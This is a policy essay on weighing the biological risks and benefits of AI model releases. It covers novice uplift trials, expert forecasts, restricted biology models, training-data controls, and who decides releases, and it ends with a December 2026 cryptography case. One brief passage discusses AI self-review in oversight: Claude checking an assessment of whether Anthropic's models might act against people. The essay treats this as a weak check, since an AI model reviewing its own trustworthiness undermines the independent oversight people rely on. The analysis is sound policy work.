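An unmodified virus is a fairly stable baseline. The harm it would do can change as people gain immunity, as happened with the 1918 virus, but this usually takes years. The baseline for an AI model is what people could do without it, and that changes much faster. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial, run in the summer of 2025, of how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, companies launched four new leading models during the trial.

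The choice of baseline can determine whether a new model looks dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on a test of practical virology knowledge, counting only the questions it did not refuse. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored about three percentage points lower, while experts scored 21.6 percent, nearly a third of the new model's score. SecureBio reasonably said the new model was not a distinct step change in biological capability, but someone who compared it with a world without AI would reach a different conclusion from the same score.

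Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large cumulative change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 20 percent. NSABB regarded even a doubling of risk as within the uncertainty of Gryphon's data, so by that standard no single release would matter, but after ten releases the chance would be about six times as high.

A fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, avoids this problem but is increasingly artificial. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show, and four of the 76 people who were supposed to work without AI admitted using it occasionally for study. The fixed baseline measures what AI as a whole has added to the danger. To find out what one company adds by releasing one model, an assessor should compare that model with the best available alternative, including models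 people can download and run themselves. Reporting both results would be sensible, just as Gryphon's readers needed more than one comparison virus.

The baseline also limits how long withholding a model makes a difference. If a rival will offer an equally capable model in six months, withholding prevents six months of the extra harm and forgoes six months of the extra benefit. A gain-of-function experiment can also lose its value when another laboratory publishes first, but reviewers of AI models have to expect this with every model.

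### What trials with novices have found

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. The control group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups attempted five laboratory tasks without human guidance over 39 four-hour sessions. Three of the tasks represented the core steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

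Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks. These numbers are too small to show whether AI helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55 percent of the control group. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the main results, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. A large uplift is therefore unlikely for beginners using those AI models.

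The same generation of models helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had also attempted. The study was fairly small, with ten people doing the written problems and 47 doing the programming. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

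*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the contrast arises only partly because AI can teach facts but not manual skill. The paper re-examined the notebooks and AI conversations from the laboratory trial for a task that involved assembling DNA. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 finished the task, which made clumsy laboratory work look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at the manual stage was 12 out of 29, or 41 percent, instead of 21 percent.

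The people who chose correctly may have been more able than the rest, so good advice would not necessarily have brought everyone up to 41 percent. But the models often gave bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They also handle badly worded questions better. The trial is good evidence about beginners in the summer of 2025, but it probably understates what beginners could do with AI at the end of 2026.

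### Risk without new information

In its information-risk test, Gryphon treated published methods as carrying no remaining risk. By that rule, a model that only passes on public knowledge adds no risk. But in both studies, the people without AI could search the same public sources, so any advantage the AI groups had came mostly from help with finding, understanding and applying what was already there. Gryphon's rule counts that help as zero. For one set of problems, Zhang and colleagues even gave novices the published paper describing the method, so the study compared reading the paper with AI to reading it without.

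Relman objected to the rule because people could misuse new combinations of old information. A controlled trial can at least measure how much a model's summary of such information helps someone with a task similar to an attacker's.

Models may also have learned things that published papers leave out. OpenAI tests for this with multiple-choice questions, written with Gryphon Scientific, that are meant to be obscure to anyone who does not work in the field or has not tried the procedure. A specialized biology model scored 81 percent on them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). But choosing an answer from a list is much easier than guiding a beginner through a procedure. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a task teaches more than reading about it.

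An assessor could keep three of Gryphon's four questions and replace the one about publication by asking how much more a person of a given skill can do with the model than with everything else available. The answer could vary a good deal with skill. Trained technicians can often recognize bad advice and follow good advice, but beginners may be unable to do one or the other. Beginners might gain less from a model than competent technicians, the hardest group to judge under Gryphon's rule. METR wants trials with teams of experts, but warns that experts are harder to recruit and that success in original research is harder to define.

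### Alternatives to an unrestricted model

NSABB's question to Gryphon about alternatives applies to AI with little change. The unique benefit of an unrestricted model is whatever a safer version would not provide. Developers can make a safer version by limiting who may use it, building a narrower tool, or leaving hazardous data out of training.

OpenAI combines restricted access with a specialized tool in GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for biology and drug research. To use it, an organization must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit access to approved users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). At first only American customers could apply, but since September 2026 OpenAI has accepted eligible organizations worldwide. Because it vets its customers, OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to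 refuse sophisticated biology questions and does not automatically block answers as the model writes them. The model still refuses malicious requests that would help someone make a biological weapon.

OpenAI developed GPT-Rosalind-5.5 from its general model, GPT-5.5, and compared the two. The table shows the four tests of benefit and three of the six tests of hazard.

| What the test measures | OpenAI treats it as | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
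|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | Benefit | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| Genomics | Benefit | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| Applied life sciences research | Benefit | 63.4% | 58.8% |
| Help with real laboratory work | Benefit | 63.2% | 55.8% |
| Finding faults in unpublished laboratory procedures | Hazard | 53.3% | 44.1% |
| Unwritten knowledge relevant to biological threats | Hazard | 81.1% | 78.3% |
| Finding faults in virology experiments | Hazard | 51.2% | 53.7% |

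On these scores, the specialized model offers scientists only slightly more than the general one. The practical difference may be larger for scientists whose questions the general model refuses. But the specialized model's narrower purpose did not make it less hazardous. It did better than GPT-5.5 on three of the six hazard tests and slightly worse on the others, so its safety depends mainly on which customers OpenAI chooses.

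Vetting works best against outsiders, but Gryphon considered insiders the most likely attackers, and the people in Anthropic's five cases were scientists. OpenAI requires its customers to guard against insiders and can withdraw access, which should help, though the customers must do much of the monitoring. Vetting also burdens legitimate users. A small laboratory without a compliance department will probably find it harder to qualify than a drug company, even if its research is just as useful.

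The largest gains on the benefit and risk sides of the table are for nearly the same skill, troubleshooting laboratory procedures. OpenAI counts it as a benefit in one test and a hazard in another, and gives no combined figure. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October, again reports the two kinds of test in separate sections. Gryphon similarly left NSABB without a combined figure, although OpenAI, unlike Gryphon, has numbers for both benefits and risks.

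Leaving data out of training is more practical for models trained on genetic sequences and proteins than for models that have read much of the internet. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites two such biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, whose developers excluded some data on viruses. Both models then did worse on tasks involving viruses, as intended, but this also made them less useful to people who study viruses in order to stop them. The effect was also reversible, since Evo 2's predictions about viruses that infect people improved when several of the same researchers trained it further on such viruses.

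An excluded capability thus stays out of reach only while the missing data are hard to get. Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling the data with five "biosecurity data levels." Most biological data would be at the lowest level, with no restrictions. Controls would be stricter for data more likely to give a model a dangerous capability. The highest level would cover data on virus variants with more dangerous properties than known natural ones. For the most sensitive data, researchers could send their programs to a secure computer and take away only results that someone had checked. Officials would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that was causing a major outbreak.

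The levels take their name from laboratory biosafety levels but do not correspond to them, and less evidence supports them. The proposal assumes that a model needs data of a certain kind to gain a closely related capability. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict how well viruses will do from genetic sequences alone, without the experimental data that the upper levels would protect. If models can generalize this way, the levels will need revision. The controls would also apply mainly to new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public. Still, they would affect very few biologists, and if they worked, developers could release some models openly with less concern that others would retrain them for harm.

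### One trial design for benefit and hazard

OpenAI's benefit and hazard scores can't be meaningfully subtracted because the tests differ in difficulty and in the value of a correct answer. A controlled trial that used the same design for benefit and hazard would be easier to interpret. In a hypothetical trial, researchers recruit 400 biology graduates. Half try to find out why a test of vaccine quality is giving wrong results, and the other half attempt a harmless stand-in that requires similar skills to a hazardous task. For each task, 100 people have the new model and 100 have the best tools they would otherwise use.

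| Task | Success without the model | Success with it | Ratio | Difference | 95% range for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 points | 6 to 34 points |
| Stand-in for hazard | 5% | 10% | 2 | 5 points | −2 to 12 points |

The model helps attackers more than scientists when judged by the ratio, but it helps scientists four times as much as attackers when judged by the difference. Both figures are correct, but the difference is the right measure for counting extra successes, while the ratio shows how much an existing danger grows.

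The trial also produced a clear result for the legitimate task and an unclear one for the stand-in, whose range includes zero. The second result is unclear because few people succeed at the stand-in, so it does not show that the model is safe. The researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 percent. Hong and colleagues had the same difficulty. A company that runs small trials will therefore tend to show its model's benefits but find nothing definite about its hazards.

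Even perfectly accurate results would not show whether the model does more good than harm. Suppose that scientists attempt such tasks 10,000 times a year, and that each extra success saves 0.01 lives on average, after allowing for the chance that nobody uses the result or that another method would have supplied it. Suppose also that attackers make *n* attempts a year, and that each success has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an epidemic that kills 100,000 people:

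> expected lives saved per year = (10,000 × 0.20 × 0.01) − (*n* × 0.05 × 0.001 × 100,000) = 20 − 5*n*

The model prevents more deaths than it causes only if attackers make fewer than four attempts a year. The trial supplies only two of the seven numbers behind this result, the 20-point benefit (0.20) and the 5-point hazard (0.05). Anyone who concludes from those two that the model is worth having is assuming something about the other five.

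The two results are more useful for comparing versions of a model. Suppose the researchers repeat the trial with a restricted version and find an uplift of 18 points on the legitimate task and one point on the stand-in. The result is 18 − *n*. The restricted version keeps 90 percent of the benefit and 20 percent of the hazard, provided that the restrictions do not change how many people attempt an attack. The unknown number of attacks cancels, as the chance of an accident did in Gryphon's ratios. The restricted version is better than the full one if attackers make more than one attempt every two years, and better than no model if they make fewer than 18 a year. An assessor who does not know whether *n* is 1 or 15 can therefore still rank the two versions. However, distinguishing an uplift of one point from one of five would take a far larger trial.

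The hazard-side comparisons all depend on how well the stand-in represents the real task. Developers already use harmless substitutes. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra included simulated laboratory work on three benign organisms. But safeguards designed to catch dangerous requests may let a harmless one through, so the trial could overstate how much help an attacker would get. It could also understate the difficulty of an attack if it gives participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, as Hong and colleagues' trial did.

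The stand-in task, growing cells, may not be specific to hazard, because it is also routine in medical research. The AI group's better results could equally appear in a study of how AI helps students. Whether the uplift is a benefit or a hazard depends on who gets it, which is a reason to measure the effect of vetting users as well as the effect of the model.

### Estimates of epidemic risk

A laboratory trial can't show how many attackers there are or how many people an epidemic would kill, so researchers have turned to expert judgment. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* sets out a model with six parameters, including the number of people with the resources and intent for an attack, their technical and operational success, the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths. Its estimates draw on past cases, comparable events in other fields, interviews and a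 forecasting survey. GovAI tries to estimate how likely an attack is, which Gryphon had not done, but a laboratory trial can inform only the technical part of its model.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* is the largest survey of experts on this subject. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models reached several capabilities that were then hypothetical. This fivefold increase adds 1.2 percentage points of risk, or at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

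One of the hypothetical capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94 percent of individual experts on such questions, according to METR, and the models of late 2026 score far above the expert baseline, so at least this condition has probably been met. That doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5 percent, because the experts who gave that estimate were judging a combination of capabilities, and they answered before the laboratory trial showed how little a model's high test score might help a beginner.

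Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared this kind of judgment with the trial's results. Before the results were known, they asked 77 people what share of novices would complete the three core tasks. The median forecasts were 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. The actual results were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with forecasts of 30 and 40 percent. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with 8 and 16 percent. The groups were small, so the order could be partly chance, but these results are a reason not to treat expertise in virology as expertise in forecasting what novices can do.

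Learning the results changed the forecasts only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. The median forecast for that case was 0.7 percent, a little over double the original figure. The forecasters evidently thought much of the risk depended on things other than the skills the trial measured.

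These forecasts at least estimate the absolute risk, but they don't measure it. In the first round, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200. The range narrowed after the forecasters saw the trial results and each other's forecasts, which may be because they learned something or merely because they moved toward the group. Their median prediction was that 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests that this could be too low.

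Some skeptics consider the evidence for an AI-related threat thin. Rodriguez and colleagues report that when AI failed to raise completion rates, some people saw this as confirmation that unwritten laboratory skill is a strong barrier, while others thought the models were not yet good enough. People worried about the risk concede part of the skeptics' case. Pannu and colleagues described the existing studies as few, small and based on different assumptions about the threat. Scientists had fully demonstrated only one of the capabilities the paper listed as examples. No one had yet published an outside biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences.

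The skeptics are right that high test scores do not establish a danger of epidemics. Their best evidence is also limited, because it comes from a trial that tested only beginners using mid-2025 models and was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate. A new trial of current models with both beginners and trained technicians would test both views. METR estimates that the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and notes that most of this was fixed, so testing an additional model on the same participants' tasks would add little to the cost.

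## Who decides about an AI model, when, and by what rule

Someone still has to decide whether to release a new AI model after a good trial. In the gain-of-function review, the agency that had funded the research shared the assessment work with a contractor, an outside board and the public. An AI developer usually assesses its own model and decides alone whether to release it, sometimes within weeks.

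### How independent the assessors were

NIH had funded the H5N1 experiments, and it also paid and supervised Gryphon, so by a strict standard the assessment was not independent. But NIH did not control every step. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, is a useful comparison because it sets out who does what.

| | Virus review, 2014–2017 | AI model under Anthropic's policy |
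|---|---|---|
| Who had a stake in the result | NIH, which funded the research | Anthropic, which sells the model |
| Who set the questions | NSABB, whose voting members came from outside the federal government | Anthropic |
| Who did the assessment | Gryphon, under contract to NIH | Anthropic |
| Who could challenge it | Anyone, at public meetings before the decision | External reviewers, and readers of a partly redacted report |
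| Who decided | The White House and HHS, NIH's parent department | Anthropic |

The open meetings probably improved the virus review more than using an outside firm did. When critics objected in January 2016 that Gryphon had compared modified viruses with the deadly 1918 strain, the firm had time to add a milder comparison before the board made its recommendations. Critics who first see an AI developer's assessment after the model is released can influence only the next model.

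Some of Gryphon's conclusions did not suit NIH. Its findings on pandemic risk assessment, for example, weakened the main case for the H5N1 experiments. But a client can also influence a study by setting its scope, and Gryphon's contract covered only influenza and coronaviruses.

AI developers have a larger conflict of interest than NIH did. NIH would not have lost its income if the experiments had stopped, but a developer earns money from its releases. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to convince investors that their businesses are growing fast while assuring governments that their models are safe.

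Two decisions are evidence that developers' self-assessment doesn't always end in a full release. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that it would at first limit the strongest capabilities to trusted testers. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But outsiders seldom hear about restrictions that a company considered and rejected.

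Anthropic has added some outside checks. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request external review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). The company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

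Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a much weaker check, in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews an assessment of whether Anthropic's models might act against people's interests. Claude may catch errors with little effort, but it is one of the models whose trustworthiness is in question.

Anthropic states in its policy that third parties, rather than developers themselves, should probably decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June the company called for governments to have the authority to block risky models.

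The US government already intervenes in some releases, though mostly out of public view. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. These reviews provide an external check on developers, but people outside government can't tell what standard officials apply or whether they consider benefits. NSABB debated both questions in public.

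### Eight months against seven weeks

Gryphon's study took eight months, and the funding pause lasted more than three years. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind had released four models in seven weeks. At that pace, a company would release 15 to 20 models during an eight-month study.

The comparison is a little unfair, because Gryphon examined a whole field of research. The US policy of July 2026 allows about 90 days to review a single pathogen project, but even that is slow for AI. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If so, a 90-day review would use up an American developer's entire lead, and a 30-day review would use up a third of it.

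Rushing also makes assessments worse. In 2024, Anthropic finished a set of evaluations three days late, said the delay had improved their quality, and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. At its recent pace, DeepMind would make more than ten releases in six months.

One solution is to do the slow analysis before a particular model exists. Anthropic suggests that a single analysis could cover a broad category of models. Gryphon's accident model similarly let reviewers judge a new experiment without commissioning a new study. For AI, assessors could analyze a range of capabilities under stated safeguards, then check only whether each new model falls within that range. They would have to repeat the analysis if a model exceeded the range or the company loosened the safeguards.

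### What to settle before the results arrive

A risk benchmark is the most important thing to agree on early, because a company with a finished model will be tempted to find its risk acceptable. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, an older paper from an AI policy think tank, gives the example of "a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI." Such an increase in risk is measurable in principle, but the benchmark would also need a time period and a rule on whether it applies to one model or all of them. If ten developers each added the full 0.01 percentage points, the combined increase would be about 0.1 percentage points.

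Current estimates are too rough to enforce such a low limit. Even the middle half of the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey differed by a factor of 200, so a regulator could adopt the limit and still not know whether a model exceeded it. A limit on something measurable, such as uplift in a laboratory trial, would be easier to enforce, but someone would have to justify the link between the trial result and the epidemic risk.

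Assessors should also choose the baseline before they see the results, because otherwise a developer could pick whichever one makes its model look safer. IAPS would measure a model's added risk against a world without AI. For its threshold on help with new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic compares a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Either baseline is defensible, but the same model will look more dangerous when compared with a world without AI.

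Templates could save time in assessing benefits. A developer would state who will use the model, what those people would otherwise use, how much a restricted version would help them, and when outsiders can check the claim. Much of this would stay the same from one model to the next. Reviewers could also check a company's earlier forms against what happened. If it had predicted that 1,000 research groups would benefit and only 100 did, reviewers would have good reason to discount its next prediction.

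The tests themselves are harder to settle. Anthropic writes that AI is changing too fast for it to specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and in May it revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic also said that ruling out that a model had crossed another threshold, on automating AI research, required judgments "more subjective than we would like."

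Revising a bad threshold is better than keeping it, but a company that can revise its own threshold can also loosen it when it would block an upcoming release. As a simple protection, the company could report the next model's results under both the old and new thresholds, so that readers could see whether the change had affected the decision.

### Where benefits already count

Anthropic's policy explicitly allows the company to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. Part of the framework's stated purpose is to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs" for the world at large. The company's risk reports are meant to explain whether it believes the risks of training or deploying its models are "justified by their corresponding benefits to the world." Neither statement gives a unit of measurement or requires the benefits to be unique to the model. Read literally, they could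 allow the company to count every benefit of a model, including those a safer version would also provide. NSABB's principle that benefits must justify risks was just as vague, but NSABB added a separate test for safer alternatives.

Benefits can also influence who gets access. In 2024, Anthropic planned to judge partners who wanted looser safeguards by "their overall trustworthiness and the beneficial nature of their use-case." OpenAI requires a clear public benefit from organizations that want to use its GPT-Rosalind biology models. A claim about the benefits of one laboratory's project is much easier to check than a claim about benefits to the world, and it is closer to what P3CO reviewers examined.

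Official rules for AI seem to be developing mainly around hazards. The July 2026 policy on pathogen research calls for officials to weigh the benefits of medical countermeasures, but it exempts most purely computational work. Amodei has proposed five principles for AI legislation, none of which is a requirement to assess benefits: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the most advanced AI.

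Amodei considers it a mistake to ask only whether AI's benefits are worth its risks, because developers can reduce the risks with better safeguards. That is a good reply to someone who wants to accept or reject AI as a whole. But safeguards also stop harmless requests, as Anthropic's biology blocks did, and choosing how much to block requires some idea of what those requests are worth.

### Requiring a benefit assessment

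A government could require developers to publish a formal benefit assessment alongside the hazard assessment. The best argument for this is that beliefs about benefits already influence release decisions. If a company thinks a model's benefits justify its risks, outsiders should be able to read the reasoning and look for mistakes. A regulator who sees only hazards also can't tell a restriction that sacrifices little benefit from one that sacrifices a lot. NSABB could exempt most vaccine work from extra review because Gryphon had studied the benefits of that work.

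The main objection is that benefit claims are easy to inflate. Because an expected benefit is the product of several terms, five in the earlier formula, small errors multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unrestricted model would save 20 more lives a year than a restricted one but cause 50 more expected deaths. If the developer is 25 percent too optimistic about each term, the benefit roughly triples:

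> 20 × 1.25⁵ = 61 lives

The developer would then conclude, wrongly, that the unrestricted model was better. No single estimate would look outrageous, so a reviewer might not notice.

A popular model does so much ordinary good that its total benefit could, on paper, outweigh almost any biological hazard. Assessors can avoid this problem by counting only the benefits unique to the riskier version. This also makes the assessment smaller, since it has to cover only the few uses that the restrictions affect. Estimates of those benefits could still be too optimistic, so someone other than the developer would have to check them.

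### Hazard ceilings alone

Others would judge a release only by its hazards, and would refuse it or require stronger safeguards if those hazards exceeded a fixed limit. Inflated estimates of the benefits then couldn't affect the decision. Outsiders can test for many hazards before a release, whereas benefits may take years to appear. A limit also protects people who would share the risk of an epidemic but gain little from the model.

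Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are roughly that a developer whose model could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons should show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm." They include no exception for models with large benefits.

The objection is that whoever sets the ceiling still weighs the benefits. "Significantly" could mean a 10 percent increase or a doubling, and a regulator who thinks biology models will cure diseases will probably allow more than one who doesn't. A fixed ceiling hides this judgment and applies it to every model, including one that would mainly be used to protect people.

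Leaving benefits out of the assessment also removes only one source of bias. GovAI's model of bioterrorism has six parameters. If the risk is their product, a developer that understates each by 20 percent will report about a quarter of the true risk (0.8⁶ = 0.26). A risk ceiling therefore needs independent estimates as much as a benefit assessment does.

Competition makes a voluntary ceiling hard to keep. Before February 2026, Anthropic had promised to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other companies did. It gave up that approach because the world might become less safe if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued. This could be true, but it is a claim about benefits that every developer can make. If five companies each say they must stay ahead because they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. A government that imposed the same ceiling on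 all of them would avoid this problem within its borders, though not abroad.

### Prohibiting defined capabilities

The third approach is to ban certain capabilities, whatever a developer says about risks or benefits. A company would know the rule before it spent money on training, and officials would not have to negotiate over each model. This makes most sense for capabilities with almost no legitimate use. One of Anthropic's thresholds describes a model that could replace scarce experts, from design to dissemination, in developing a new weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. It is hard to imagine a benefit that would justify giving the public the whole of that capability.

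But the complete capability consists of smaller skills that scientists need, such as finding faults in laboratory procedures. Banning those skills would block much useful work, but if the ban covers only the complete capability, people may be able to combine the skills themselves. The US ban on dangerous gain-of-function research has a similar difficulty, because officials must decide what counts as a "substantial risk."

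Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. A ban on creating a capability could therefore punish a company for what it discovers during safety testing, and discourage it from testing. A ban on releasing or using the capability avoids this problem. Such a ban seems defensible if it is narrow, but someone should first assess the benefits of the whole category it covers, because no one will assess them afterward for each model.

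### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent case outside biology raised all these questions. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

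People who spoke to Reuters said that the NSA had gone further and asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-powered cryptography research, and that all three had done so. VandeHei was less sure that all three had complied, and the joint statement does not mention a pause. Geo News reports that the NSA was also considering security clearances for sensitive work, limits on what commercial users could do, and a right to see significant findings first.

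Similar work from Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use. The difference suggests a sensible rule for disclosure, which developers could adopt in advance. They would publish a weakness if nobody depends on the system, and otherwise give defenders time to replace it.

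The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure of weaknesses in encryption but opposes slowing the search for them. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptography earns trust by surviving attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on that. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, said there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at finding weaknesses, because the world was already replacing its older encryption.

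This argument is stronger for cryptography than for viruses, because a mathematical weakness exists whether or not anyone finds it, while an experiment can create a new virus. Defenders already have a replacement for the affected systems, but the finding could leak before they have installed it.

A simple example shows what a pause would have to achieve. Suppose that defenders need 12 months to replace a system once they learn of a weakness, and that a hostile government will discover it independently in month 15. If American researchers find it now, defenders finish in time unless the finding leaks. A leak after one month would leave systems exposed for 11 months. If the researchers instead pause for six months, defenders finish in month 18, so systems are exposed for three months even without a leak. With *p* as the chance of a leak now and *q* as the chance after the pause, the expected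 exposure is:

> research now: 11*p* months
>
> research after a six-month pause: 11*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 + 8*q* months

If a leak is equally likely with or without the pause, the pause always makes things worse. If the companies use the time to improve their security, the pause can help, but only when the current chance of a leak is above 27 percent. These numbers are invented, and the real calculation is more complicated. The government has already warned the public, so defenders can replace vulnerable systems during the pause, which reduces the harm from pausing. A formal assessment would have to estimate how much continued research would add to that warning.

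People who accept the same numbers could still disagree about who should decide. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research because it has a strong interest in encryption. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

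The government's strong interest is also a reason for caution, because the NSA both protects American systems and breaks other countries' codes, so it could benefit from a weakness nobody else knows about. Its position resembles NIH's in the virus review, but it faces less outside scrutiny. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that much of the cryptography community distrusts the NSA, that the civilian standards agency had named no affected algorithms, and that the experts who know the details are apparently sworn to secrecy.

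The companies' joint statement contains no risk–benefit assessment. It gives two reasons for testing: to learn what models can do before their release and to give defenders time to act. It does not estimate how much time defenders need or how likely a leak is. US agencies said on 2 December that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat," but the NSA did not specify which systems were affected, according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Without this information, outsiders could not make a good assessment of their own.

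Some secrecy was justified, since naming the algorithms could have shown attackers where to look. But without naming them, the government could explain why it preferred pausing research to continuing it under tighter security, and who checked that judgment.
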